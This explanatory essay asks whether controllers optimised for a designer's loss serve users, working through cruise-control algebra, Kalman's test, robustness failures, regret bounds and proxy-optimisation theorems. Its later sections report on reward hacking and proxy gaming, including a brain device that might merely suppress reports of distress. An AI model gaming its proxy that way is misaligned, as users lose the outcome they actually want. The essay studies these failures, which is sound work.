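# Does a controller that is optimal for its designer serve its users' values?

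## What is an optimal controller, and how can it miss what its users want?

An automatic controller is a rule that turns what a machine measures into what the machine does. A thermostat contains a simple controller that turns on the heating when the room falls below a set temperature. Cruise control measures a car's speed and adjusts the throttle. In a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn to make walking easier, the controller uses the movement of the legs to set the torque (the turning force) at the joints. Engineers also call the rule a control law, and machine-learning researchers call it a policy. It may be one line of arithmetic or a large neural network.

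Many different rules would hold a car near 100 km/h, so a designer needs a way to rank them. Designers usually do this with a loss, also called a cost, which is a single number that grows as the machine behaves worse. Machine-learning researchers often use a reward instead, which is a loss with the sign reversed. Most losses add up several things that the designer wants to keep small. Each of these things is a criterion, and the number that multiplies it is its weight.

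Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a small steering example. Their loss has two criteria: the squared distance between the car and its intended path, summed over a series of moments, and the amount the steering angle changes from each moment to the next. A heavy weight on steering changes makes the car steer gently but drift slightly off the path, while a light weight keeps it close to the path even if that takes large movements of the wheel. The weights can reflect real drawbacks, such as wear on the steering, but engineers also adjust them until the car behaves as they would like.

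An optimal controller is the rule with the lowest loss among the rules the designer allows. It is optimal only for a particular loss and a particular model of how the machine and its surroundings behave.

### A car that corrects its speed

Take a car that has strayed a little from its set speed. Write x for the error in metres per second, so that x = −1 means the car is going 1 m/s too slowly. The controller chooses the acceleration u, and the error changes at exactly that rate:

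dx/dt = u

The designer dislikes two things, being off speed and accelerating hard. The loss therefore adds up the squares of both over the whole trajectory, that is, over the entire course of errors and accelerations from the start of the correction onwards:

J = ∫ (q·x² + r·u²) dt

Here q is the weight on speed error and r is the weight on acceleration, both greater than zero. Squaring penalizes going too fast as much as going too slow, and penalizes one large error more than several small ones.

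Which rule makes J smallest? A little algebra settles it. The rate of change of x² is 2·x·u. Over the whole correction x² goes from its starting value x(0)² down to zero (if the error never died away, the loss would be infinite), so the integral of 2·x·u is −x(0)² whatever rule the car follows. That fact allows J to take a more revealing form:

J = √(qr)·x(0)² + ∫ (√q·x + √r·u)² dt

No rule can change the first term. The second is a sum of squares, so it cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero only if √q·x + √r·u = 0 at every moment. Hence the best rule is

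u = −k·x, with k = √(q/r)

and no other rule, however elaborate, does better. The car pushes back against its error in proportion to the error, and k fixes how hard. This is the simplest case of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. The general theorem in Murray (2010), in *Optimization-Based Control*, covers machines with many measurements and many inputs; for this car it yields the same k and the same lowest loss, √(qr)·x(0)².

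Only the ratio of the weights matters, as Boisgérault also points out in *Optimal Control*, because doubling both q and r doubles every score without changing the ranking of the rules. Suppose the designer chooses q/r = 9, which gives k = 3. A passenger who minds harsh acceleration more, with q/r = 1, would want k = 1.

If the car is 1 m/s too slow, the designer's rule starts with an acceleration of 3 m/s², which feels like a firm push in the back, and after one second only 5% of the error remains. The passenger's rule starts at 1 m/s² and leaves 37% of the error after one second. Over the whole correction, the designer's rule accumulates a third as much squared speed error as the passenger's and three times as much squared acceleration. Each rule is exactly optimal for the weights that produced it, so the difference comes from the weights and not from a mathematical mistake.

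The ratio of 9 comes from what the designer will tolerate, not from physics. Murray repeats Bryson and Ho's textbook advice to set each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value of that quantity, then adjust the weights by trial and error until the compromise looks right. A designer who will accept errors of 1 m/s and accelerations of 3 m/s² gets q = 1 and r = 1/9, a ratio of 9. A passenger who will accept the same error but only 1 m/s² of acceleration gets a ratio of 1. In Murray's example of a jump jet hovering on its own thrust, the engineer starts by assuming that an error of 1 cm in one direction, 10 cm in the other and 5 degrees of tilt are equally bad. The resulting controller is optimal under that assumption, but a pilot might have weighed the errors differently.

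### Where the gap comes from

The alignment gap is the difference between the criteria and weights behind a controller and those of the people it serves. It can arise in three ways.

A user can care about the same criteria as the designer but weight them differently, as the passenger above does with speed error and acceleration. The right weights can also depend on the vehicle's job. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might put more weight on comfort than other cars do, and that an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians.

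**Criteria left out.** If the designer forgets about acceleration, r shrinks towards zero in the formula and k = √(q/r) grows without limit, so the car lurches violently at the smallest error. The lowest achievable loss, √(qr)·x(0)², also shrinks to zero, so the controller's score approaches perfect as the ride becomes unbearable. Russell (2014) argues more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* that optimising an objective that depends on only some of a system's variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those others.

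A designer can also omit a criterion while seeming to include it, by measuring a proxy instead. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, imagines a device that steers brain activity to make its user less distressed. No sensor measures distress directly, so the engineers reward the controller for lowering *reported* distress. The controller might then relieve the distress or make the user less inclined to report it, and the loss would be the same in either case.

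**Different surroundings.** *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) describes a self-driving car that learned to drive in the deserts of Arizona, where the risk of collision is low, and now drives in the centre of Naples. Even if its designer and driver agreed on every criterion and every weight, the car would be wrong for Naples, because the same speed on a crowded street carries a much higher risk of killing someone. The car's driving reflects the risks in Arizona, so an observer who assumed it was optimal for Naples would wrongly conclude that its designer put little weight on human life.

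Real cars do run into situations that their designers did not plan for. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo's driverless taxis, by then in 15 US cities, kept meeting such situations. That November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco because several of its cars could not find a way through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A stranded car is poor evidence about its designer's weights, though, because it can get stuck in a flood whatever its makers value.

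The three problems need different fixes. Adjusting the weights in the loss would satisfy a passenger who wants a gentler ride, but it can't restore a criterion that is missing from the loss. A car that has the right weights but is wrong about Naples needs more accurate information about the city.

### Designers, users and everyone else

Besides the designer who writes the loss and the user who rides in the car or wears the exoskeleton, a controller nearly always affects third parties who never chose it. In San Francisco, these were the drivers stuck behind the robotaxis.

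Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, affects such people in a less visible way. When the leading car in a line slows slightly, the disturbance dies out if each car behind brakes a little less than the one in front of it. Engineers call such a line string stable. If each car brakes a little more, the disturbance grows as it travels backwards and can end in a phantom jam, a standstill with no apparent cause. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) tested seven systems on the market in field tests. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that covers tests on seven models from two manufacturers, reports that all of them were string unstable. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) cites experiments and simulations in which commercial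 systems may have worsened traffic flow. The driver of such a car may be content with it, because the jam forms behind. These tests can't show whether the manufacturers left the following traffic out of their loss or gave it a small weight, but the people in the queue are delayed in either case.

A user's interests can also conflict with other people's. Gerdes and Thornton consider a car whose loss counts injury to everyone equally. In an unavoidable accident, it might hurt its own occupant more in order to spare others, which its owner is unlikely to appreciate. A car that weights its occupant's injuries heavily might instead give pedestrians little protection, because hitting a pedestrian generally injures the occupant less than hitting another vehicle does. A controller can therefore fit a selfish user's values closely and still endanger other people. Many users are not selfish, though,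 and pedestrians' safety is one of their own criteria.

Professional ethics does not settle whom an engineer should serve. Khargonekar and Sampath's *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* quotes the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which obliges engineers to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first and also to act as faithful agents of their employer or client. A robotaxi passenger is usually neither employer nor client, so the code covers her as a member of the public. It protects her from injury but gives little guidance on whether k should be 3 or 1.

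Some users also hold rules that they are unwilling to trade against other goals, such as never driving through a red light to save time. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) accordingly treats norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue.

### From Wiener's warning to Bontempi's question

The worry that an optimal controller can miss what its users want is about as old as the theory of optimal control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His examples include a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. They also include a machine that learns to wage war from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what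 the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

Such cases led Wiener to warn that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for its users to step in, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The speed condition matters because a passenger can usually press the brake, which leaves her better off than the owner of the runaway factory, although braking does not change k. The more important difference for users is that the factory owner both chooses the purpose and suffers from it. He wanted profit and asked for bottles. The designer with q/r = 9 may have specified exactly what he wants, and the passenger still gets a ride she dislikes. Wiener's warning concerns the gap between what a person wants and what that person specifies. When the designer and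 the user are different people, they may also want different things.

Later writers mostly stayed with the problem of specifying the objective. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) describes a "standard model" that AI shares with control theory, statistics, operations research and economics, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that outside the laboratory, people have very little chance of stating that objective completely and correctly. In an essay for the website OpenMind, he complains that these fields offer little guidance on how to identify the purposes people really desire. This is slightly unfair to control engineering, since textbooks do contain recipes for choosing weights, such as Bryson and Ho's. But that recipe ends in trial and error, and the engineer judges when to stop.

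In August 2025 the computer scientist Gianluca Bontempi, of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, asked this question from the user's side, using the example of a self-driving car whose control law sets its speed. He assumes that a law produced by a design process must be more or less optimal for some criteria, and asks whether those are the criteria that matter to the person who ends up using the car. He suggests that this person might care about the risks of a late arrival, an uncomfortable ride, an accident or a fine. He also asks whether anyone could find out how the loss function weighted the criteria, and proposes inferring the weights from the car's behavior. The user cannot look them up, because she receives the finished car without the designer's loss function.

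## Does being optimal make a controller good?

For the car that corrects its speed, the rule u = −k·x is optimal when k² = q/r, where q is the weight on speed error and r is the weight on acceleration. Every positive k is therefore optimal for some loss. A slow controller with k = 0.01, which takes more than a minute to halve a speed error, is optimal when q/r = 0.0001. An aggressive one with k = 100 is optimal when q/r = 10,000. An engineer who calls this car's controller "optimal" without naming the loss tells the buyer only that k is positive, which means that the car moves towards its set speed.

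Calling a controller optimal gives the buyer even less information if the engineer may choose any loss. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) point out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, that any control system, even an unstable one whose errors keep growing, is optimal for some loss. It is more useful to ask which controllers are optimal for some *reasonable* loss. The mathematician Rudolf Kalman answered that question in 1964 for a large class of machines.

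### Kalman's test

Kalman's theorem covers linear machines with a single input, such as one throttle. A machine is linear if doubling every error and every command doubles its response. The controller has to measure the machine's whole state, meaning all the numbers that determine how it will move next, and combine those numbers in a fixed linear formula. The loss has to be a weighted sum of the squared errors and the squared input, with a positive weight on the input and no negative weights on the errors.

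The test uses what engineers call the return difference. To measure it, an engineer could cut the wire that carries the controller's command to the throttle and send a smooth wave of frequency ω into the throttle's side of the cut. The car responds, the controller reacts, and a wave of the same frequency comes out on the controller's side. The return difference is the wave that went in minus the wave that came back, divided by the wave that went in. It is a complex number, because the returning wave can differ in timing as well as height, but only its size matters here. With the wire reconnected, feedback divides any disturbance at that point by the return difference, so it shrinks the disturbance if that size is above 1 and enlarges it if the size is below 1.

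Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some loss of this kind if and only if its return difference has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. The result assumes that the input can influence every part of the state and that the control law responds to every part. Obermayer and Muckler put the same result more practically, saying that a control law is optimal exactly when feedback reduces the effect of variations in the machine's components.

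For the speed-correcting car, the size of the return difference is √(1 + k²/ω²). This is above 1 at every frequency, so every positive k passes the test, as the formula for k showed.

The test is harder to pass for a machine that runs away from its set point when left alone, as a self-balancing scooter falls over. In the simplest model, the error grows at a rate equal to its own size:

dx/dt = x + u

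With u = −k·x the error changes at the rate (1 − k)·x, so it dies away for any k above 1. The square of the return difference's size is

((k − 1)² + ω²) / (1 + ω²)

For a stable controller, this is at least 1 only if k is at least 2. Completing the square, as for the car, gives q/r = k·(k − 2) for the matching weights. When k is between 1 and 2, the controller is stable, but q would have to be negative, so the designer's cost would reward errors. The table gives the totals for a correction that starts from an error of 1.

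| k | Total squared error | Total squared input | q/r for which k is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 8 |

The controller with k = 1.5 pushes so weakly that the error lingers, and it ends up with more error and more total effort than the one with k = 2. The controller with k = 3 uses the same effort as the one with k = 1.5 but leaves a quarter of the squared error. Kalman's test therefore identifies a real fault, because no one who cares only about error and effort should choose k = 1.5.

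But a controller can fail the test and still be good. Suppose the car's throttle lags slightly, so that the actual acceleration approaches the commanded one with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The state now includes the actual acceleration, which the rule u = −k·x ignores. The return difference then falls below 1 at high frequencies for every k, so the rule is never optimal for a loss of Kalman's kind. Yet with k = 1, the car returns to its set speed without overshooting, and feedback enlarges disturbances at the throttle by at most 7%. A passenger would hardly notice the difference between this controller and an optimal one.

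### How a different loss can rescue any rule

Kalman's losses contain no cross-product term, which would multiply an error by the input. Such terms arise naturally, for example when the scooter's designer minds how abruptly the error changes. The loss then includes the square of dx/dt, which is (x + u)² = x² + 2·x·u + u². If the designer puts a weight of 3 on this square, a weight of 1 on u² and no separate weight on the error, the optimal rule is exactly k = 1.5. The controller that wasted both accuracy and effort is the best one available for a designer who also wants gentle movements, because k = 2 is more abrupt.

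With cross-products allowed, every linear rule is optimal for some quadratic loss. The proof takes one line. Choose any k and define the loss as

J = ∫ (u + k·x)² dt

This loss can't be negative, and it equals zero whenever the machine follows the rule u = −k·x. A scooter that follows the rule with k = 0.5 falls over, yet its loss is still zero, the best possible score. The loss penalises only departures from the rule, so it doesn't measure anything people want from a scooter. A designer who allows cross-products in the loss therefore needs a separate reason to think it reflects what people want.

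Very different losses can also lead to the same rule. For the speed-correcting car, the integral of 2·x·u is the same for every rule that brings the error to zero, so adding a multiple of it to the loss changes all their scores equally. The losses k²·x² + u² and (u + k·x)² therefore rank those rules in the same order, although the first looks like a compromise between accuracy and comfort and the second penalises only departures from the rule u = −k·x. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, derived the general conditions under which two losses give the same optimal feedback law for a given machine. This matters for attempts to recover a loss from behaviour.

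The overlap can also help users. Obermayer and Muckler cite a 1958 result by Sherman about predicting a signal whose random variation follows the bell curve. For such a signal, the predictor with the smallest mean squared error is also the best under any measure that treats overshooting and undershooting alike and grows with the size of the error. A designer who squares errors and a user who minds them in proportion to their size would then want the same predictor, even though they disagree about how bad a large error is.

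### Optimal for the model, fragile in the plant

In *Good, Bad or Optimal?* (1971), the control engineers H. H. Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran argued that quadratic-optimal control of industrial plant is usually not feasible and can have serious defects. Safonov and Fan (1997) quote their main technical reason in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*. A plant has many feedback loops, and the gain of each one (how strongly it responds) can change. Rosenbrock and McMorran considered it essential that the plant keep an adequate margin of stability when the gains change "in all combinations", but optimal control theory did not include this requirement.

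Early attempts to apply the theory confirmed these concerns. Safonov and Fan describe a design study for a Trident submarine in which the optimal controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Another study, for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, ended by recommending "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theoretical design. Both controllers minimised their losses for their designers' models, and the problems came from what those models left out.

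Michael Athans of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading proponent of optimal control and a consultant on the submarine study, responded by trying to find out what had gone wrong. In 1975 his student P. K. Wong proved that a system with an optimal controller that measures the full state remains stable even when the gain in any or all of its control inputs falls by half or rises without limit. A year later Safonov and Athans added that the system also remains stable when the timing of each input shifts by up to 60°, a sixth of a cycle.

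For a machine with one input, both figures follow from Kalman's inequality. If the scooter's motor delivers only a fraction m of the commanded push, the scooter stays upright as long as m·k exceeds 1. Every optimal controller has k of at least 2, so any m above one half is enough. A controller with k = 1.5 is stable but not optimal, and it fails once the motor loses a third of its strength. A loop begins to oscillate when the returning wave exactly matches the one sent in. Under Kalman's inequality, the difference between these two waves is at least as high as the wave sent in, so when they have equal height they must be at least 60° apart.

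This was a substantial answer to Rosenbrock and McMorran, since it covered simultaneous changes of gain. But the guarantee requires a loss with no cross-product term coupling state and input (Bernhardsson and Åström, *Control System Design*; Miller 1992, a master's thesis on robust control). It also holds only for the machine as modelled. In the model, the speed-correcting car is stable for any k, however large. If its throttle acts 0.2 seconds late, any k above about 7.9 makes the speed swing ever more widely around the set point. A designer with q/r = 64 would choose k = 8 and get an unstable car.

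The most restrictive condition is that the controller must measure the whole state. The textbook chapter *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems* develops the theory on this assumption but calls the assumption unrealistic for many practical systems. Engineers usually use a Kalman filter to estimate the missing values from noisy measurements. The filter and the control law are each optimal for their own task, and for a linear machine with bell-curve noise the combination is optimal too. But Safonov and Fan recount that in 1978 J. C. Doyle showed, with a simple counterexample, that adding the filter can shrink the stability margins almost to nothing.

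Doyle's example is an unstable machine with two state variables, only one of which has a sensor. With moderate settings, the optimal controller fails to stabilize the machine if the actuator is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than the model assumes. To be cautious, a designer might then multiply both the weight on errors and the assumed strength of the disturbances by a hundred. The resulting controller is still exactly optimal, but it fails to stabilize the machine if the actuator is just 0.7% too strong.

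Optimisers can exploit a model's errors in finance too. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, recall that when investors tried Harry Markowitz's method for choosing the best mix of assets, the resulting portfolios did worse than those chosen by people, and even worse than an equal split. The method systematically put too much money into the assets whose returns had the largest estimation errors, because overestimating an asset's return makes it look like a better investment than it is.

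Rosenbrock and McMorran were therefore right about the controllers that most plants would have received, but wrong if their complaint extends to optimal controllers with full measurements and an accurate model. Control theorists kept optimising, and much of their remedy was to add the missing criterion, robustness, to the loss. From 1981 onwards, G. Zames and others developed H-infinity control, which minimises the largest amplification at any frequency instead of an average over all frequencies. Engineers could use it to limit the damage from errors in the model.

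### What optimality does provide

A controller that is optimal for a loss with positive weights on all its criteria is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other allowed rule improves on one criterion without getting worse on another. If another allowed rule had less error and no more acceleration, for example, it would have a lower loss, so the controller would not be optimal.

An optimal controller is also consistent in how it trades comfort against accuracy. Suppose that a car uses k = 3 when it is too slow and k = 1 when it is too fast. Over one correction of 1 m/s from each side, its squared errors add up to 0.67 and its squared accelerations to 2. A car that uses k = 2 in both directions has the same total squared acceleration but a squared error of only 0.5. The lopsided car gives up a lot of comfort for a little accuracy when it is too slow, though the same loss of comfort would gain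 much more accuracy when it is too fast. This is a mistake under a loss that treats both directions alike. But an owner who fears speeding fines more than late arrivals may want a stronger correction when the car is too fast, in which case the symmetrical loss is wrong for her.

In *Linear Controller Design*, Boyd and Barratt (1991) make the more modest and more useful argument that optimal controllers show what is possible. In one of their examples, a controller has to hold an output steady against noise without using too much actuator effort. They plot every achievable combination of steadiness and effort as a shaded region. No controller can reach the combinations outside it, whatever method the engineer uses. The Pareto-optimal designs lie on the border. When Boyd and Barratt add a limit on overshoot, the border moves, and the strip between the old border and the new one contains the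 combinations that the limit rules out.

For the speed-correcting car with an initial error of 1 m/s, the border is the curve where the total squared error multiplied by the total squared acceleration equals 1/4. Each positive k gives one point on this curve, and no controller can bring the product below 1/4. A customer who demands a squared error of 0.1 and a squared acceleration of 1 therefore can't have both, because their product is only 0.1. The slope of the curve shows how much the squared acceleration rises for a small reduction in squared error. The rise is nine times the reduction at k = 3 and equal to it at k = 1.

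On this view, a designer who adjusts the weights by trial and error is moving along the border. Boyd and Barratt point out that this method misses the Pareto-optimal designs inside any dent in the border, because those designs do not minimise any weighted sum. The designer can reach them by minimising the largest of the weighted criteria instead. With either method, the computer finds designs on the border and a person chooses among them.

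The map is useful even to someone who does not want an optimal controller. Boyd and Barratt note that there is a strong argument for a simple controller if it performs only slightly worse than the best possible one. One could defend the cruise control that ignores its throttle lag this way.

### "Optimal" as a justification

A person decides when to stop adjusting the loss, so the final loss partly reflects that person's judgement. Obermayer and Muckler found that designers were already working this way in the early 1960s. They quote two engineers, Reynolds and Rynaski, who admitted to using the loss as a "cut-and-try" parameter and said that the real criterion was the judgement they applied along the way. This is sensible engineering, but if a designer adjusts the loss until the ride feels right, minimising that loss is no further evidence that the ride is right.

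Laufer and colleagues argue that people use "optimal" as if it showed that a decision is good. Sometimes people leave out the goal and speak of an optimal workforce strategy or an optimal economic policy, which Laufer and colleagues call a category error. Naming the goal doesn't make the decision good either. Replacing "minimise" with "maximise" in an otherwise identical problem produces the worst decision instead of the best, yet each is optimal for its stated goal.

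People also fit losses to decisions they have already made. Anyone can present any decision as the solution to an optimisation problem by restricting the options and choosing a suitable objective. For example, any linear controller u = −k·x minimises the loss (u + k·x)². In practice, a retrofitted objective would be harder to spot because it would look more respectable, perhaps with familiar criteria and plausible weights.

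A stated objective can mislead even when nobody has retrofitted it. Laufer and colleagues observe that car companies advertise safety as their aim, although a car whose only objective was safety would stay parked. Safety is more likely a constraint, a minimum the design must meet while pursuing other goals. This matters to users because an optimiser tends to do no more than a constraint requires. If a housing developer must include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats and otherwise maximises profit, the optimal building will probably contain that number and no more. A car that keeps the minimum legal distance from cyclists and otherwise minimises travel time would pass them at that distance whenever leaving more room would take longer.

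The mathematics also does not show why a criterion is missing. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a shirt company that minimises its textile costs by switching to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company may not have known about the conditions, or it may have left them out of the objective on purpose. The optimisation problem and the optimal factory are the same in both cases. To tell carelessness from intent, an investigator would need evidence about the people who wrote the objective.

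## When does minimising the designer's loss also serve the user?

The designer's optimal controller is also optimal for the user if their losses rank all the allowed rules in the same order. The losses can look different, as they do for the speed-correcting car. If the designer finds the optimum, the losses only have to agree on which rule is best. In both cases, the designer also needs an accurate model of the machine, because the best rule in the model may do badly on the real machine.

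Designers will rarely meet these conditions exactly, so it matters how much a mismatch harms the user. The usual measure is regret, which is the user's loss under the designer's optimal controller minus her loss under the available controller that is best for her.

### Wrong weights

For the car that corrects its speed, regret has an exact formula. Under the rule u = −k·x, the squared error over the whole correction adds up to x(0)²/(2k) and the squared acceleration to k·x(0)²/2. A user with weights q and r therefore suffers a loss of (q/k + r·k)·x(0)²/2. Her own best gain is √(q/r), which brings the loss down to √(qr)·x(0)². Write s for the designer's gain divided by hers. Dividing the first loss by the second gives

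user's loss / its minimum = (s + 1/s)/2

| s | Designer's q/r divided by the user's | User's loss divided by its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.005 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.05 |

A passenger who wants k = 1 but gets k = 3 has a loss two-thirds higher than she would at k = 1. Her loss would be the same if the car were three times too sluggish for her.

Near the optimum, a small change in the gain leaves the user's loss almost unchanged. The extra loss grows with the square of the error, so a gain that is 10% too high raises the loss by only 0.5%. The gain also depends on the square root of the weights, which further reduces the effect of errors in choosing them. If the designer sets q/r to double the right value, the user's loss rises by just 6%. This is reassuring about rough recipes such as Bryson and Ho's, at least when the designer's guess is in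 the right region. But if the gain is s times the user's optimum, then for large s the loss is about s/2 times its minimum, which has no upper limit.

The formula assumes that the user's loss is a sum of squares. A passenger who feels sick whenever the acceleration exceeds 2 m/s² has a loss that jumps at that point. After a speed error of 1 m/s, the designer's rule starts with an acceleration of 3 m/s², so the factor of 1.67 would understate the problem for her.

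### Losses that nearly agree

Most controllers have no such formula, but a general bound applies to any controller that acts in steps. Suppose the designer's and user's losses for a single step differ by at most ε in every state and for every action. Suppose also that both discount the future by a factor γ below 1, so a loss t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a loss now. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the designer's and user's total losses under any given policy differ by at most ε/(1−γ).

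Write D and U for the designer's and the user's total loss, d for the policy that minimises D, and u* for the policy that minimises U. Then

U(d) ≤ D(d) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ D(u*) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ U(u*) + 2ε/(1−γ)

The middle step holds because no policy has a lower D than d. The regret U(d) − U(u*) is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, so the designer's choice could add a fifth of the whole range to the user's loss. This can happen if two policies both have a designer's loss of 0.5 per step, but the user's loss is 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other. The designer has no reason to prefer either, and the wrong pick adds 0.2 per step to the user's loss, or 20 in total. If the designer's loss were instead 0.1 below the user's everywhere, the designer's choice would add nothing to the user's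 loss. For language models, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula, rather than a bound, for the true reward lost by training on an imperfect reward.

The assumption is demanding because it must hold "whatever the state and whatever the action", and a designer can check a loss against people's judgements only in a sample of situations. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that agreement in most situations guarantees little. In their example, an automated agent sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings that divert one train, and 0 to the setting that makes them crash. An agent could share the first three values exactly but give the crash a value of 1, and it would then choose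 the crash despite being right about three of the four settings.

Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and one wrong value among them is enough to make the agent pick the worst setting. The situation is a little better when people regard some settings as perfect, because the agent must then misjudge all of those too before it picks the worst one. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, some value function can meet any standard of average accuracy short of perfection and still have the worst possible state as its optimum. They add that the function in their proof is not a natural one, and that the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce anything like it.

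A hand-written loss such as q·x² + r·u² has only two adjustable numbers, too few to produce a hidden spike of this kind. A neural network trained on people's judgements has millions, so the theorem is more relevant to learned losses.

### A missing criterion

Suppose an electric car on a winter trip has 10 kWh to divide between driving (x) and heating the cabin (y), so x + y = 10. The user's utility, which she wants to maximise, is √x + √y, so each extra kWh spent on either use is worth less to her than the one before. The designer counts only the energy spent on driving, x.

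The car starts at x = 2, where her utility is 4.24. As the designer's optimiser shifts energy from heating to driving, her utility rises to 4.47 at x = 5, then falls to 4.24 at x = 8 and 3.16 at x = 10, where the heater is off. Each kWh moved is worse for her than the one before. When the last 0.1 kWh is taken from the heater, she loses 0.32 of utility from heating and gains less than 0.02 from driving.

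A designer who had tried only values of x from 2 to 5 would have found that the user's happiness always rose with x. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed something similar in monetary policy. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts his observation that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes related observations by Campbell on public policy and by Kerr on universities that reward grades while hoping for knowledge. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern, who was writing about audits of teaching at British universities.

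This is too strong as a universal law. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes it in a table of limits on AI but marks it as unproven. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a positive correlation between a measure and a goal doesn't show that maximising the measure maximises the goal, but also that not every measure becomes harmful when it is optimised. If the driver's utility were x + y, moving energy between the two uses would never hurt her. If it were 2·x + y, the designer who ignores heating would give her exactly what she wants.

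In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when leaving something a person values out of a robot's objective is bound to be ruinous. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. She gives a robot a fixed proxy objective that counts only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

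Their theorem needs two assumptions. First, for any given level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than that level (mathematically, the feasible states at or above each level form a compact set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, however low, the robot eventually reduces the person's utility to that level. Diminishing returns typically make the first assumption true, as they do for the driver. The more of an attribute she already has, the less utility she gains from the next unit of resources put into it.

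Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they optimise only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same happens if they optimise any other pair.

The competition for resources carries over to a car, since a cruise control can only correct errors faster by accelerating harder. The fixed proxy does too, at least between software updates. But the omitted attribute usually has a lower limit. Cabin heating can't go below zero, which is why the driver's utility stops falling at 3.16, and the engine limits how hard a cruise control can accelerate. The theorem's prediction of "arbitrarily low" utility is therefore wrong for most machines of this kind, although the limit may still be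 low enough to allow a crash.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, so the robot can only do good. In the battery example, however, it could do nothing, because every unit used for driving is taken from heating. The second remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy so that it always counts the attributes that currently matter most to her. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react, which recalls Wiener's warning about machines too fast to interrupt. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in their model is to turn it off at once. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

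Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, also studies when maximising a proxy does harm. Cross and colleagues report that Neth found the earlier model insightful but too narrow, because a proxy might count every attribute and still be simpler than the person's real utility. They took up the suggestion and proved that such a proxy can fail as well. When resources are limited, maximising a proxy that counts every attribute leads at worst to the Pareto-optimal state that the person likes least, and some proxy does lead there. A restaurant's purchasing agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might, with the wrong trade-off, serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

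In the battery example, a designer who includes heating but gives driving twice its proper weight maximises 2√x + √y and ends at x = 8. The driver's utility there is 4.24, about 5% below her best. If driving gets ten times its proper weight, her utility falls to 3.46. Including a criterion at roughly the right weight recovers most of the benefit, but giving it only a token weight is little better than leaving it out.

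### Can a proxy be safe to improve?

The results so far concern a controller that has reached the designer's optimum. Real training often stops earlier, so a user might want the stronger guarantee that no improvement by the designer's measure makes things worse by her own. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards unhackable if it has this property, and hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

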